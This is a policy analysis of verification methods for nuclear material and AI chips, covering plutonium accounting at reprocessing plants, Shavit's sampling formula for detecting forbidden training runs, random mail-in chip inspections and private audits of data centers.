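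When a French MOX plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator estimated the holdup in the gloveboxes at about 8 kg of plutonium. By 2009, workers cleaning the gloveboxes had collected 22 kg, and French officials projected that the total might reach 39 kg. That would be 31 kg more than the operator's estimate, or almost four SQs.

In the best-known British case, accounting found a large loss, but slowly. A pipe at Sellafield's THORP reprocessing plant started leaking dissolved fuel into a sealed cell in or before August 2004. When the operator discovered the leak on 20 April 2005, the cell contained 83,000 liters of liquid with about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 SQs. In *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, Livens and Bodel describe how the safety systems failed. A float had stuck in the gauge that should have detected the liquid. A sample from August 2004 contained uranium, a clear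 sign of a leak, but nobody acted on it because the teams were unsure who was responsible for monitoring.

Accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, and it took another month to find the leak. Their calculations depended on laboratory results and could take more than a month after each processing campaign. The plutonium had never left the building, and the operator recovered it, but regulators did not let the plant restart until January 2007. The accounts revealed a loss that the safety instruments had missed, but only after at least eight months, which a diverter could have used to make bombs.

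### More frequent balances

In 2001, THORP's operator and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described near-real-time accounting at the plant as fully operational. But after the leak, the operator said that its accounts were not designed to follow material so closely.

Near-real-time accounting means closing the balance every few days, so that less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. If the 800-tonne plant closed 40 balances a year, 200 kg would pass through in each period. An uncertainty of 1% would be 2 kg, and the detectable loss would be 6.6 kg, less than one SQ. But 40 tests at a 5% false-alarm rate have an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm a year. Keeping the yearly false-alarm rate at 5% raises the detectable loss to about 9.3 kg (own calculations, assuming independent errors and no uncertainty about the plutonium inside the equipment).

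That last uncertainty matters a great deal in practice. A full stocktake takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so the operator cannot do one every week. Near-real-time accounting instead relies on measuring or estimating the plutonium while the plant runs. Kuperman and colleagues cite a total uncertainty of 6% for one such measuring system at Rokkasho. Lovett was more optimistic, because most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in storage tanks where the operator can measure it. He cited an estimate that near-real-time accounting could detect a loss of 18 kg in a week or 24 kg over a year, even with measurement errors of 1%. He thought that errors of 0.3% should make the 8 kg goal achievable.

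Slow diversion is harder to find than a sudden loss. A diverter who takes 0.2 kg in each of 40 periods collects 8 kg in a year, and each theft is far smaller than the 2 kg uncertainty. Statisticians therefore watch for a change in the slope of the running total of MUF. They can correct for a steady measurement error once they know the plant's usual pattern, but a diversion that began when the records did could look just like a steady error.

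### The critics and the IAEA's reply

Kuperman and colleagues conclude that safeguards at such plants cannot come close to giving timely warning that one bomb's worth of material is missing, even in a country as cooperative as Japan. They expect worse results where a state resists inspection, and advise against building or expanding the plants until the safeguards meet their goals.

According to the IAEA's 2019 guidance for designers of reprocessing plants, verifying a large plant as thoroughly as a small one by measurement alone would require huge resources from both inspectors and operators. The IAEA therefore supplements accounting with other measures. Seals show whether someone has opened a tank or container, and cameras and radiation detectors record movements of material. Inspectors also check that the plant matches its declared design, and may arrive at short notice.

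Inspectors can also monitor the process. At Karlsruhe they copied readings from the chart recorders on 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies or confirm the operator's declarations. Ehinger and Johnson note that the operator could have falsified these records only with great effort, because the charts from different tanks had to be consistent with each other.

Kuperman and colleagues accept that seals and cameras are useful, but object that inspectors cannot cover every pipe, valve and pump in a reprocessing plant. They argue convincingly against relying on accounting alone, since all the published uncertainties are far too large for a yearly balance to reliably detect a loss of 8 kg. It is much harder to judge how far seals and cameras make up for this. Inspectors can calculate the chance that a yearly balance will reveal a missing SQ, but to do the same for a network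 of seals and cameras, they would first have to guess which route the diverter will take.

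## Shavit's 2023 plan to catch large training runs by inspecting chips

An owner can break a treaty on AI training without moving a single chip. Inspectors who only confirm that each chip is in its place would miss the violation. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to detect forbidden use as well as absence, and gave the first worked sample-size calculation for AI chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

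The goal is to find at least one chip that took part in a forbidden training run. The rule being enforced could limit the size of the run, ban certain training data or cap the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Shavit assumes the chip owner wants to break the rule but will do so only if the violation is likely to go unnoticed.

### The evidence on the chip

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips, and the part on each chip keeps changing during training. Shavit would have the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, save a copy of that part at random moments, on average once every ten days, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. The firmware would also compute the copy's hash,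 a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would match. The owner would store the copy, while the hash would stay on the chip or go to a server that the inspectors trust.

Inspectors either visit a selected chip or have the owner send it to a neutral site. They check the serial number to confirm that the owner has not secretly resold the chip, then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that a determined state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector would notice.

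For each hash, the owner must supply a transcript of the training run that produced it, including the settings, the data in the order it was used, and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors rerun selected parts of the training on a cluster that both sides trust and check that the results match the transcript. They can then test whether the run broke the rules without seeing the owner's data or model.

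A chip that holds weights from a forbidden run is much harder to explain away than a chip missing from a stock check, which may have an innocent explanation. But a chip may have taken part in the run without holding a snapshot of it, whereas an inspector can discover a missing chip at any time.

### Equation 1

Shavit's Equation 1 gives s, the number of chips to inspect in each inspection period:

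s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))) × (Tm / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Forbidden compute, in operations | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (one H100) |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips in the stock | 10 million |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Inspection period | 30 days |
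| p | Detection probability | 90% |

The example is one entry in Shavit's table of results. Its values of H and C correspond to a projected larger version of Chinchilla, trained on chips from a stock of 10 million Nvidia H100s.

Dividing H by a gives about 115,000 chip-days of work, equivalent to 314 chips running at full speed for a year. A chip drawn at random from the stock has about a 1 in 31,900 chance of being one of them. It must also hold a snapshot. If snapshots occur at random at a rate of f, the chance of at least one in a 30-day period is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The chance that a draw meets both conditions is therefore about 0.00003.

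The rest of the calculation uses the simple formula from the opening section, but counts chips that took part in the run instead of missing chips. A 90% chance of finding at least one requires log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.0000298), or about 77,200 draws over the year, which matches the figure in Shavit's table. The final factor, Tm/T, divides these draws among the inspection periods, which gives about 6,300 every 30 days.

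Those draws would also serve as a stock check. If about 298 chips had been missing all year, the draws would have the same 90% chance of revealing this (own calculation). The number is slightly below 314 because inspectors can notice a missing chip without a snapshot.

H is a fixed amount, so inspectors have to check a fixed share of the stock, here 0.77% a year, or 771 inspections for an owner of 100,000 H100s. Larger runs take fewer samples to find. To find a run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, inspectors would need 2.43 million samples a year from the 10 million chips. To find a run about 13 times larger than the example, they would need only 6,020.

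A snapshot from the first H operations of a training run does not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped at the legal limit of H. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, which leave snapshots that prove a violation during their second half. To catch a run of about 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to set H at half that and make about 154,000 inspections a year (own calculation). Shavit considers the gap between H and 2H tolerable because doubling the compute improves a model only modestly.

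Frequent snapshots can also slow training, because the chips in a run work in step and all of them may have to wait while one saves its weights. Taking snapshots less often increases the number of inspections needed, to about 283,000 in the example if each chip saves one every 100 days instead of every ten (own calculation).

Shavit estimated staffing for a few years ahead, assuming chips three times as fast as the H100. A cheater would need only a third as many chips, so the number of inspections triples to 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that takes about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

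The figure of 1,000 chips, or about four per working day, is a guess. Shavit thinks it is most plausible if owners bring the chips to a central place. The estimate leaves out the staff and computers needed to check the transcripts.

### The same calculation with today's numbers

Both the stock of AI chips and the largest training runs have grown since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, about 50 times as many as in Shavit's example.

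Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total in January 2026 at more than 15 million, so treating each of the 20 million chips as one H100 is a reasonable simplification. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power companies buy each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock is growing at the same rate, it will be equivalent to about 50 million H100s by late 2026.

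| Forbidden compute (H) | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 10 million chips | Inspections a year, 20 million chips | Inspections a year, 50 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 (Shavit's example) | 314 | 77,200 | 154,000 | 386,000 |
| 10^26 | 3,170 | 7,640 | 15,300 | 38,200 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 15,900 | 1,530 | 3,060 | 7,640 |

*Own calculation with Equation 1, except for the first figure in the 10 million column, which is Shavit's. Speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip, 0.1 snapshots per day, 30-day inspection periods and 90% detection.*

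At Shavit's pace of 1,000 chips a year, three inspectors could make the 3,060 checks needed for a run of Grok 4's size. Several adjustments push the number up:

- Setting H at half of Grok 4's compute, so as to catch a run of that size in total, doubles it.
- Leading developers now often train with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers that Shavit assumed, which roughly doubles the speed of a chip. This doubles the number of inspections again.
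- A cheater would choose the fastest chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the same run would fit on fewer than half as many chips.

Together these adjustments bring the total to about 28,000 inspections a year, which would require 28 inspectors (own calculation). Inspectors can avoid the last adjustment by giving fast chips a proportionally higher chance of selection. Real training runs leave part of each chip's capacity idle, so a cheater needs more chips than Equation 1 assumes, which helps the inspectors.

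The number of inspections needed will fall for a rule that covers only frontier training runs and rise for one that covers runs above a fixed size. Epoch AI finds that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the stock of chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends last, the number of inspections needed to catch a frontier run will halve every year, while the number needed to catch a run of fixed size will rise 2.5-fold. A rule against runs of 10^25 operations would already be demanding to enforce. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that a single site could do more than 20 such runs in a month, and GPT-4 took roughly twice the compute in Shavit's example. If better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, enforcement will need hundreds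 of inspectors, even as frontier runs become easier to catch.

### Stretching a run and sharing it among owners

Shavit shows in an appendix that a cheater gains little by using fewer chips for longer. With half as many chips, each inspection is half as likely to find one, but the run takes twice as long, so inspectors make twice as many checks. If a run would have used 20% of the stock and the cheater uses 1% of those chips for 100 times as long, the probability of detection falls only from 90% to about 87%. For smaller runs the change is negligible.

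Stretching a run delays discovery: if a cheater spreads a one-month run over a year, the chance of exposure in any given month drops from 90% to about 17% (own calculation). The delay also hurts the cheater, since rivals who start later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that this makes training runs of more than about nine months not worthwhile.

The opposite strategy is to use many chips briefly, so that most of them never save a snapshot. This backfires because total chip time stays the same, and so does the expected number of snapshots, but they are spread over more chips. Shavit's example run uses 3,819 H100s for 30 days, and about 3,600 of them would hold a snapshot. If the run used ten times as many chips for three days, about 9,900 would hold one (own calculation).

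Splitting a run among several owners helps a cheater more if inspectors audit only some of them. Suppose 20 companies, each with 100,000 H100s, contribute equally to the example run. Inspectors who audit one company with 771 checks, which would normally give a 90% chance of detection, would have only an 11% chance of finding a chip from the run. A government that wanted to evade a treaty could order its companies to split a run this way.

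Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's entire stock of chips. In the example, auditing all 20 companies at the same rate brings the detection probability back to 90%, but requires about 15,400 inspections a year instead of 771 (own calculations). Inspectors can no longer concentrate on one suspicious owner and ignore the rest. Shavit thinks such wide coverage is probably feasible only for the largest runs. Wide coverage may be easier to organize than it sounds, because five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the sample has to include the smaller owners too, or a cheater will use their chips.

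### Missing firmware and exempt chips

Equation 1 assumes that every chip saves snapshots, but no chipmaker has deployed firmware that does so. Without snapshots, f is zero, and no number of inspections would find evidence of forbidden training. Inspectors could still look for missing chips.

Chipmakers have some experience with similar restrictions, such as the firmware Nvidia used to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics processors. But snapshot firmware would have to withstand much stronger opponents. An owner might install it only shortly before an inspection, so the chip would need to report earlier that it was running the right version. A state might also conspire with its own chipmaker to include a secret way to turn off the logging. Shavit noted in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments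 might not be able to upgrade or even find them.

The transcript check is also unfinished. It builds on proof of learning, a technique that lets developers show that they trained a given model. Researchers have found ways to fool the original version. Shavit's plan needs a stricter version, because the cheater knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on faking a transcript than on the training. Requiring owners to commit to their data and settings before training would make faking harder, but it is unclear whether this would work for methods that generate data during training.

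Suppose an owner has a 50% chance of passing off a false transcript as genuine. The sampled chips from one run would probably all depend on the same transcript, so checking more of them would not improve the odds of spotting the false one. A plan designed to have a 90% chance of exposing a violation would then have a 45% chance (own calculation). Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, to discourage owners from trying to pass off false transcripts.

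Exemptions could undermine the plan even if all the technology worked. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to tell this work from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from the logging, and chips used in education and small research projects might be exempt too. The guarantee would cover only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor.

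Even a small exemption could allow a very large training run. If 1% of 20 million H100s were exempt, those 200,000 chips could in 29 days do as many operations as were used to train Grok 4 (own calculation, assuming the chips run at full speed). Shavit suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips so that they cannot train a large model together, but leaves open how inspectors would later check the owner's wiring. This seems a more serious weakness than any uncertainty about the sample size, since inspecting more of the other 99% would not reveal what the exempt chips are doing.

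### From sampled chips to monitored data centers

Later researchers kept Shavit's idea of comparing an owner's declared training with independent evidence, but most of them collect the evidence differently. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that a data center account for its chips' time and show that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run. They keep memory snapshots as one option and suggest that a secure processor next to the chip could save the snapshots. They think engineers could design and test one version of this device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

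Baker, Kulp and colleagues list six ways to check compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Security features inside the chip would in principle reveal the most, but they have unsolved technical problems and may require owners to replace insecure chips. Two other methods use devices outside the chip to record its network traffic or power use, and some of these devices could work with existing hardware. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still describes chips that certify their own workloads as something designers could build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty mostly need more research or remain speculative.

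Researchers have also become more concerned that small sites could be used for large training runs. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small ones too. They propose putting verification hardware inside data centers and using a jointly verified data center to check the results confidentially. Shavit's formula allows for chips in different buildings, but only if inspectors sample from a stock that includes all of them.

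The newest proposals rely on continuous measurement instead of occasional visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have operators declare their workloads, and suggests limiting the bandwidth between chips so that they can run models but not train large ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record a hash of all data entering or leaving a data center, and the owner would later have to match this hash with its declared work. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including when it was secretly training a model while supposedly serving users.

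If such monitoring worked, inspectors would have evidence about every chip in a data center and would no longer need to sample chips to find a forbidden run. They would still have to establish that no chips were running elsewhere. The fingerprinting proposal explicitly leaves out undeclared chips, and Baker and colleagues treat finding them as a separate task from checking known data centers. Scher and Thiergart would start that task with visits to count the chips and install cameras. These visits require access to the buildings but no new technology.

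## The proposal to call in randomly chosen chips for inspection

Checking a random sample of chips on site is expensive because the sample may be spread over many buildings in several countries. In October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald suggested that owners mail the chosen chips to the inspectors instead. Their proposal appeared in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The proposal covers chips under US export controls that companies have exported from the United States.

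### Registry, draw and return

The plan in *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) starts with a registry at BIS. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip would have to report its serial number, model, end user and intended location. Grunewald and Aird expect this to take about one full-time employee at each exporting company. The United States introduced a similar reporting rule for high-performance computers in 1996, but no longer uses it.

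Every two weeks, BIS would draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send in those chips at short notice. The chips would go to the nearest of about 30 offices of the US Commercial Service, the government's trade-promotion service. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and use the package receipt to confirm that the chip came from the expected place. They would return the chip within a day or two.

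If a chip does not arrive or fails the inspection, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners or inspect the owner's premises. It could also issue a temporary denial order to stop the owner from buying more controlled chips. Belfield would hold the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. This would give companies a reason to report their sales, because a company that sells a chip without telling BIS remains its registered owner and could not send it in if BIS selected it. Random selection would not cover chips that were never registered.

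Mailing also removes the reason for cluster sampling, because inspecting 500 chips costs BIS about the same whether they come from one building or 500.

### Why 229 inspections

Fist and Grunewald estimated that there were one million exported controlled chips in 2023. They set the goal quantity at 10,000 missing chips, roughly the number in a large training cluster, and the detection probability at 90%. Their formula is the simpler one from the opening section, solved for the number of inspections:

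n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S) = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229

The exact result is 229.1, so reaching 90% takes 230 inspections. To have the same chance in every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, or one for every 2,200 chips or so. Fist and Grunewald round this to one in 2,000, or 500 inspections a year. If the stock grows to 10 million and the goal stays at 10,000 chips, the formula gives about 4,600 inspections a year and the rounded rate gives 5,000.

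The 90% chance of detection applies to chips that are missing for the whole six months. If a smuggler removes 10,000 chips at a steady pace over the six months, only 5,000 are missing on average, and BIS has about a 68% chance of noticing by the end. The chance rises to about 97% after another six months (own calculations).

A goal of 10,000 is also much higher than the tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year that Fist and Grunewald consider tolerable. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), which proposed the registry and inspections to BIS, point out that some models of concern for narrower tasks, such as writing code or predicting protein sequences, take only tens to hundreds of controlled chips to train. Developers can also train such models fairly cheaply on gaming chips that the controls do not cover, so finding every smuggled chip would not stop them.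 The case for a lower goal is stronger for general-purpose models, since several smuggling operations of a few thousand chips each could together supply a large cluster.

### What the program would cost

| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three people at a central office and one at each of 30 local offices, at $300,000 each | $9.9 million |
| Replacement chips | 100 chips at $40,000 each, spread over five years | $0.8 million |
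| Cameras and scanners | Two sets per local office at $10,000 a set, replaced every five years | $0.12 million |
| Inspections | 500 at $200 each | $0.1 million |
| Total | | $10.92 million |

*Estimates by Fist and Grunewald.*

Almost all of the program's cost is fixed. At 500 inspections a year, each costs nearly $22,000, more than half the price of the chip. At 5,000 a year, the total rises only to $11.8 million, or about $2,400 per inspection. BIS could start with a pilot for less than $1 million by using some of its existing end-use checks, of which it made about 1,000 in 2021. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. The full program would cost about 2.4% of that.

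The 30 local offices could handle 30,000 inspections a year. Fist and Grunewald put the cost of a program with that capacity at $10–12 million, but making all 30,000 inspections at $200 each would bring the total to about $16.8 million. With the 2023 stock of one million chips, BIS would then have had a 90% chance of detecting a problem if just 76 chips had been missing all year (own calculations). So for about $6 million more, the plan could have aimed to detect the diversion of tens or hundreds of chips, the scale that worried Fist and Grunewald.

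### How many chips a cheater could take

At a rate of one in 2,000 a year, a missing chip has a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of escaping selection. If N chips are missing, the chance that BIS asks for at least one of them within a year is

1 − (1,999/2,000)^N

| Chips missing | Chance of detection within six months | Chance of detection within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 2% |
| 210 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 39% |
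| 1,390 | 29% | 50% |
| 4,600 | 68% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99% |

*Own calculation. The chips are missing from the start, BIS inspects one in 2,000 a year, and a request for a missing chip always exposes the diversion.*

These figures are the same for a stock of one million chips or 50 million, provided BIS keeps inspecting the same share. A cheater who takes 210 chips will probably go undetected in the first year, but later inspections can still find those chips missing. If the cheater takes 210 chips at the start of every year, BIS has a 79% chance of finding at least one of them missing within five years (own calculation), unless the owner manages to write them off as broken.

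The plan works well against a single large diverter. Grunewald and Aird describe a smuggler who sets up a real cloud company in Southeast Asia, buys about 8,000 GPUs a year and sends 80% of them to China. In the year after those 6,400 chips left, BIS would have a 96% chance of calling in at least one for inspection (own calculation).

The smuggler might still be able to present the chip for inspection. Fist and Grunewald assume that sending one back from China or Russia before the deadline would be impractical or easy to detect, but that seems doubtful for a single chip. Southern China is a few hours' flight from Singapore, and a courier could bring the chip back by hand and mail it from the declared country with a genuine local receipt. A smuggler with 4,600 missing chips would have to do this only two or three times a year. It would be much harder for a smuggler who had sold the chips and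 no longer knew where each one was. If smugglers could retrieve half of the requested chips in time, the chance of detection with 229 inspections would fall from 90% to 68% (own calculation).

### Trusted owners and small buyers

The figure of 229 assumes that every chip is equally likely to go missing. Fist and Grunewald note that BIS could inspect chips at trusted cloud companies much less often and concentrate on riskier buyers.

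Suppose trusted companies hold 800,000 of the million chips. If BIS makes all 229 inspections among the other 200,000, it has a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 2,000 chips there, whereas inspections spread across all million chips would give it that chance only for a loss of 10,000. But inspecting only the riskier owners gives BIS no chance of detecting a loss at the trusted companies. Moving 29 inspections to the trusted companies would give it a 31% chance of detecting 10,000 chips missing there, and would lower its chance of detecting 2,000 missing from the riskier owners only to 87% (own calculations). Some inspections of trusted companies are worth that small reduction, because a smuggler who runs a real cloud business will try to qualify as trusted.

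Fist and Grunewald also suggest exempting small purchases, for instance of eight or fewer chips (eight fill one common type of server), as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. The exemption would spare many small buyers, but it would also help a second kind of smuggler described by Grunewald and Aird, who sets up many shell companies in several countries and has each place small orders. Grunewald and Aird estimated that this method could bring 10 to 190,000 GPUs into China in 2025, with a central estimate of 1,500.

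Without the exemption, BIS would have a 53% chance of asking for at least one of 1,500 missing chips within a year. With the exemption, a smuggler could buy all 1,500 in 188 orders of eight or fewer and face no requests (own calculations). Inspecting small buyers at a reduced rate would be safer than exempting them. Even then, a missing chip would expose only one shell company, and BIS would have to find the others by tracing payments or shared owners.

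Grunewald and Aird expected that random inspections, combined with an effective response to missing chips, would make both smuggling methods extremely difficult to sustain. The calculations support this for the cloud company, but much less so for the shell companies.

### The 2026 version

Avellar and Grunewald call the idea "random return requests". They rate it as highly effective and think BIS could implement it in about a year. They suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a requested chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. BIS could also require owners to use an established carrier, such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to ship from an unauthorized place. The receiving offices would need secure storage and trained staff, so they suggest starting with a few high-risk locations, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A smuggler could respond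 by buying through a country the program does not yet cover.

A tight deadline leaves less time to retrieve a chip from China, but makes honest owners more likely to miss the deadline. If 2% of honest shipments arrived late, 229 requests would produce four or five false alarms. If 10,000 of a million chips were missing, the same requests would include only 2.3 missing chips on average (own calculations). BIS would therefore have to follow up every late shipment, and most of the owners it investigated could be innocent.

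Both versions of the plan rely on the routines data centers already use to replace faulty chips. Fist and Grunewald estimated in 2023 that data centers replace between 13 and 100 of every 2,000 chips a year. The supercomputing-center study that Avellar and Grunewald cite implies only about nine. Removing one more for inspection would add about 11% to that work, which is still a small burden. BIS could also lend the owner a chip from a reserve stock while it inspects the original.

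Inspectors also have to make sure they have received the right chip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could send a replica or put the requested serial number on a different chip. For example, an owner that had diverted 500 of its 1,000 registered chips could relabel and send one of the remaining chips whenever BIS asked for a missing one. If staff read only the label, the owner could pass every inspection.

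Fist and Grunewald budgeted for a camera to look for tampering and a simple plug-in scanner to verify the chip's ID. They expected an inspection to take less than ten minutes. The scanner would expose a false label if it could read an identity stored inside the chip. Attestation with the chip's built-in key would be stronger evidence, but the office would need equipment that can power up each chip model.

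### Chips that no longer come out one at a time

Owners can return a single chip only if a technician can remove it from the server, which some current servers still allow. Lenovo's *Remove a GPU and heat sink module* gives the procedure for a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. A trained technician has to shut down the whole server, and the removal takes two people and a lifting device. They pull out the server's internal assembly and unscrew the GPU with its heat sink attached.

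Nvidia's rack-scale systems are different. According to Nvidia's *Appendix B* on node configurations, a GB300 NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for this kind of rack cover replacing a tray, but not an individual GPU. Nvidia lists only two power modules and a cache drive as customer-replaceable parts in its DGX GB200 system. Wccftech's *NVIDIA recent switch to the Bianca compute board from Cordelia* reports that Nvidia had planned a board with sockets for the GB300 but dropped it because of signal problems.

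An owner of such a rack would therefore have to send in a whole tray. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* describes the procedure. A trained technician powers off the tray, disconnects it and slides it onto a lift. The technician then drains the coolant, blows out the rest with compressed air for about five minutes and fills the tray with nitrogen. Finally, the technician packs the tray in a padded carton and straps the carton to a pallet. A well-equipped data center could probably do all this in a day, but getting a pallet to an embassy within 48 hours is much harder than sending a parcel.

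Newer racks are easier to take apart. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the trays in Nvidia's latest racks have no cables and can be swapped while the rack is running. Each tray contains two boards with two GPUs each, and Nvidia has shown a board sliding in and out within seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*. If Nvidia lets customers remove these boards, owners could send in two GPUs instead of four. These systems already make up a large part of the market. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

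Sampling trays does not reduce the number of inspections if diverters also take whole trays. A million chips fill 250,000 trays, and 10,000 missing chips would fill 2,500, which is still 1%. BIS would still need 229 inspections every six months, but each would put four chips out of service instead of one. If BIS limited the disruption by calling in only one tray in 2,000 a year, its chance of detecting the loss of 4,600 chips within a year would fall from 90% to 44%. At $40,000 a chip, the GPUs in a reserve of 100 spare trays would also cost more, at $3.2 million a year instead of $0.8 million (own calculations).

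The mail-in plan therefore suits servers with removable GPUs, but for rack-scale systems BIS would probably do better to check the hardware where it is. BIS could send an inspector, or it could have the chip prove its identity over the network while trusted servers at known locations time its replies. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite costs of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the servers. That is similar to the cost of the mail-in plan, but the servers could check every connected chip. They could not locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and a smuggler with fast enough connections might make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

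## The proposal for private auditors to visit data centers

Inspecting chips where they are installed avoids having to remove them, but BIS has few people to send. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, 2026) proposes that private companies do the inspections. Importers of certain goods, such as AI chips, would have to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm, and the auditors would be responsible for detecting diversion.

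### How an audit would work

BIS could make audits a condition of export licenses or waive the license for exports that an approved auditor oversees. The November 2026 rule that Morrison Foerster describes extended licensing to five more countries, which gives BIS more opportunities to set such conditions. The Chip Security Act could also lead to audits, although Rehman notes that they are one of about four options and that the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require any of them.

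Aarne and Grunewald would let accountancy firms, testing and certification companies, chip manufacturers and new specialist firms compete for the work. Each auditor would need BIS's approval for its audit plan and would report any evidence of a violation. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could start the program in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it.

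Avellar and Grunewald propose that the owner supply an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping records before a visit. The auditor would check a sample of chips and take photographs that record the time and place. A visit can be useful even without a list of serial numbers, because the auditor may find that the building is too small for the chips that supposedly went there.

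### The estimate of 70 visits a month

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visit sites with more chips more often. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the purchase price. These figures imply a cost of about $3,000 per visit and a purchase price of about $50,000 per chip. They expect competition among auditors to bring the cost of inspections down.

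The estimate implies 420 visits in six months. Assume that all sites are the same size, each visit goes to a site drawn at random, and a visit always reveals a missing chip. With about 140 sites of about 7,100 chips each, 420 visits would then give a 95% chance of reaching any particular site. If auditors never visited a site twice in the six months, they would have the same chance with about 440 sites of 2,300 chips each. These figures are a reconstruction, not the paper's own model.

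The assumption that a visit always reveals a missing chip is a strong one. Under the proposal, an auditor counts the servers and closely inspects a few of them, which would reveal an empty rack but probably not one chip missing from a server that is still in place. If auditors closely check ten chips per visit and visit a site of 7,100 chips three times, they have only a 0.4% chance of checking any particular chip. They are much more likely to detect a larger theft. If a diverter replaced 10% of the chips at one of the 140 sites with dummies, auditors making 420 random visits across the sites, with ten close checks each, would have an 86% chance of finding at least one dummy (own calculations).

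The goal is also much stricter than that of the mail-in plan, which is to find at least one of 10,000 missing chips. If inspectors drew single chips at random from a registry of a million, they would need 299 checks for a 95% chance of meeting the mail-in plan's goal. To give every chip a 95% chance of inspection, they would need 950,000. Auditors can aim for the stricter goal only because one visit covers thousands of chips.

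Even so, a 95% chance for a random chip is an average, and a diverter does not choose chips at random. Suppose a million chips are spread over 500 sites of different sizes:

| Type of site | Number of sites | Chips at each | Visits in six months, random-chip goal | Visits in six months, 10,000-chip goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 60,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Medium | 90 | 4,000 | 360 | 90 |
| Small | 400 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
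| Total | 500 | | 420 | 132 |

*Own calculation. Auditors draw the site for each visit at random within its type, and a visit always reveals missing chips.*

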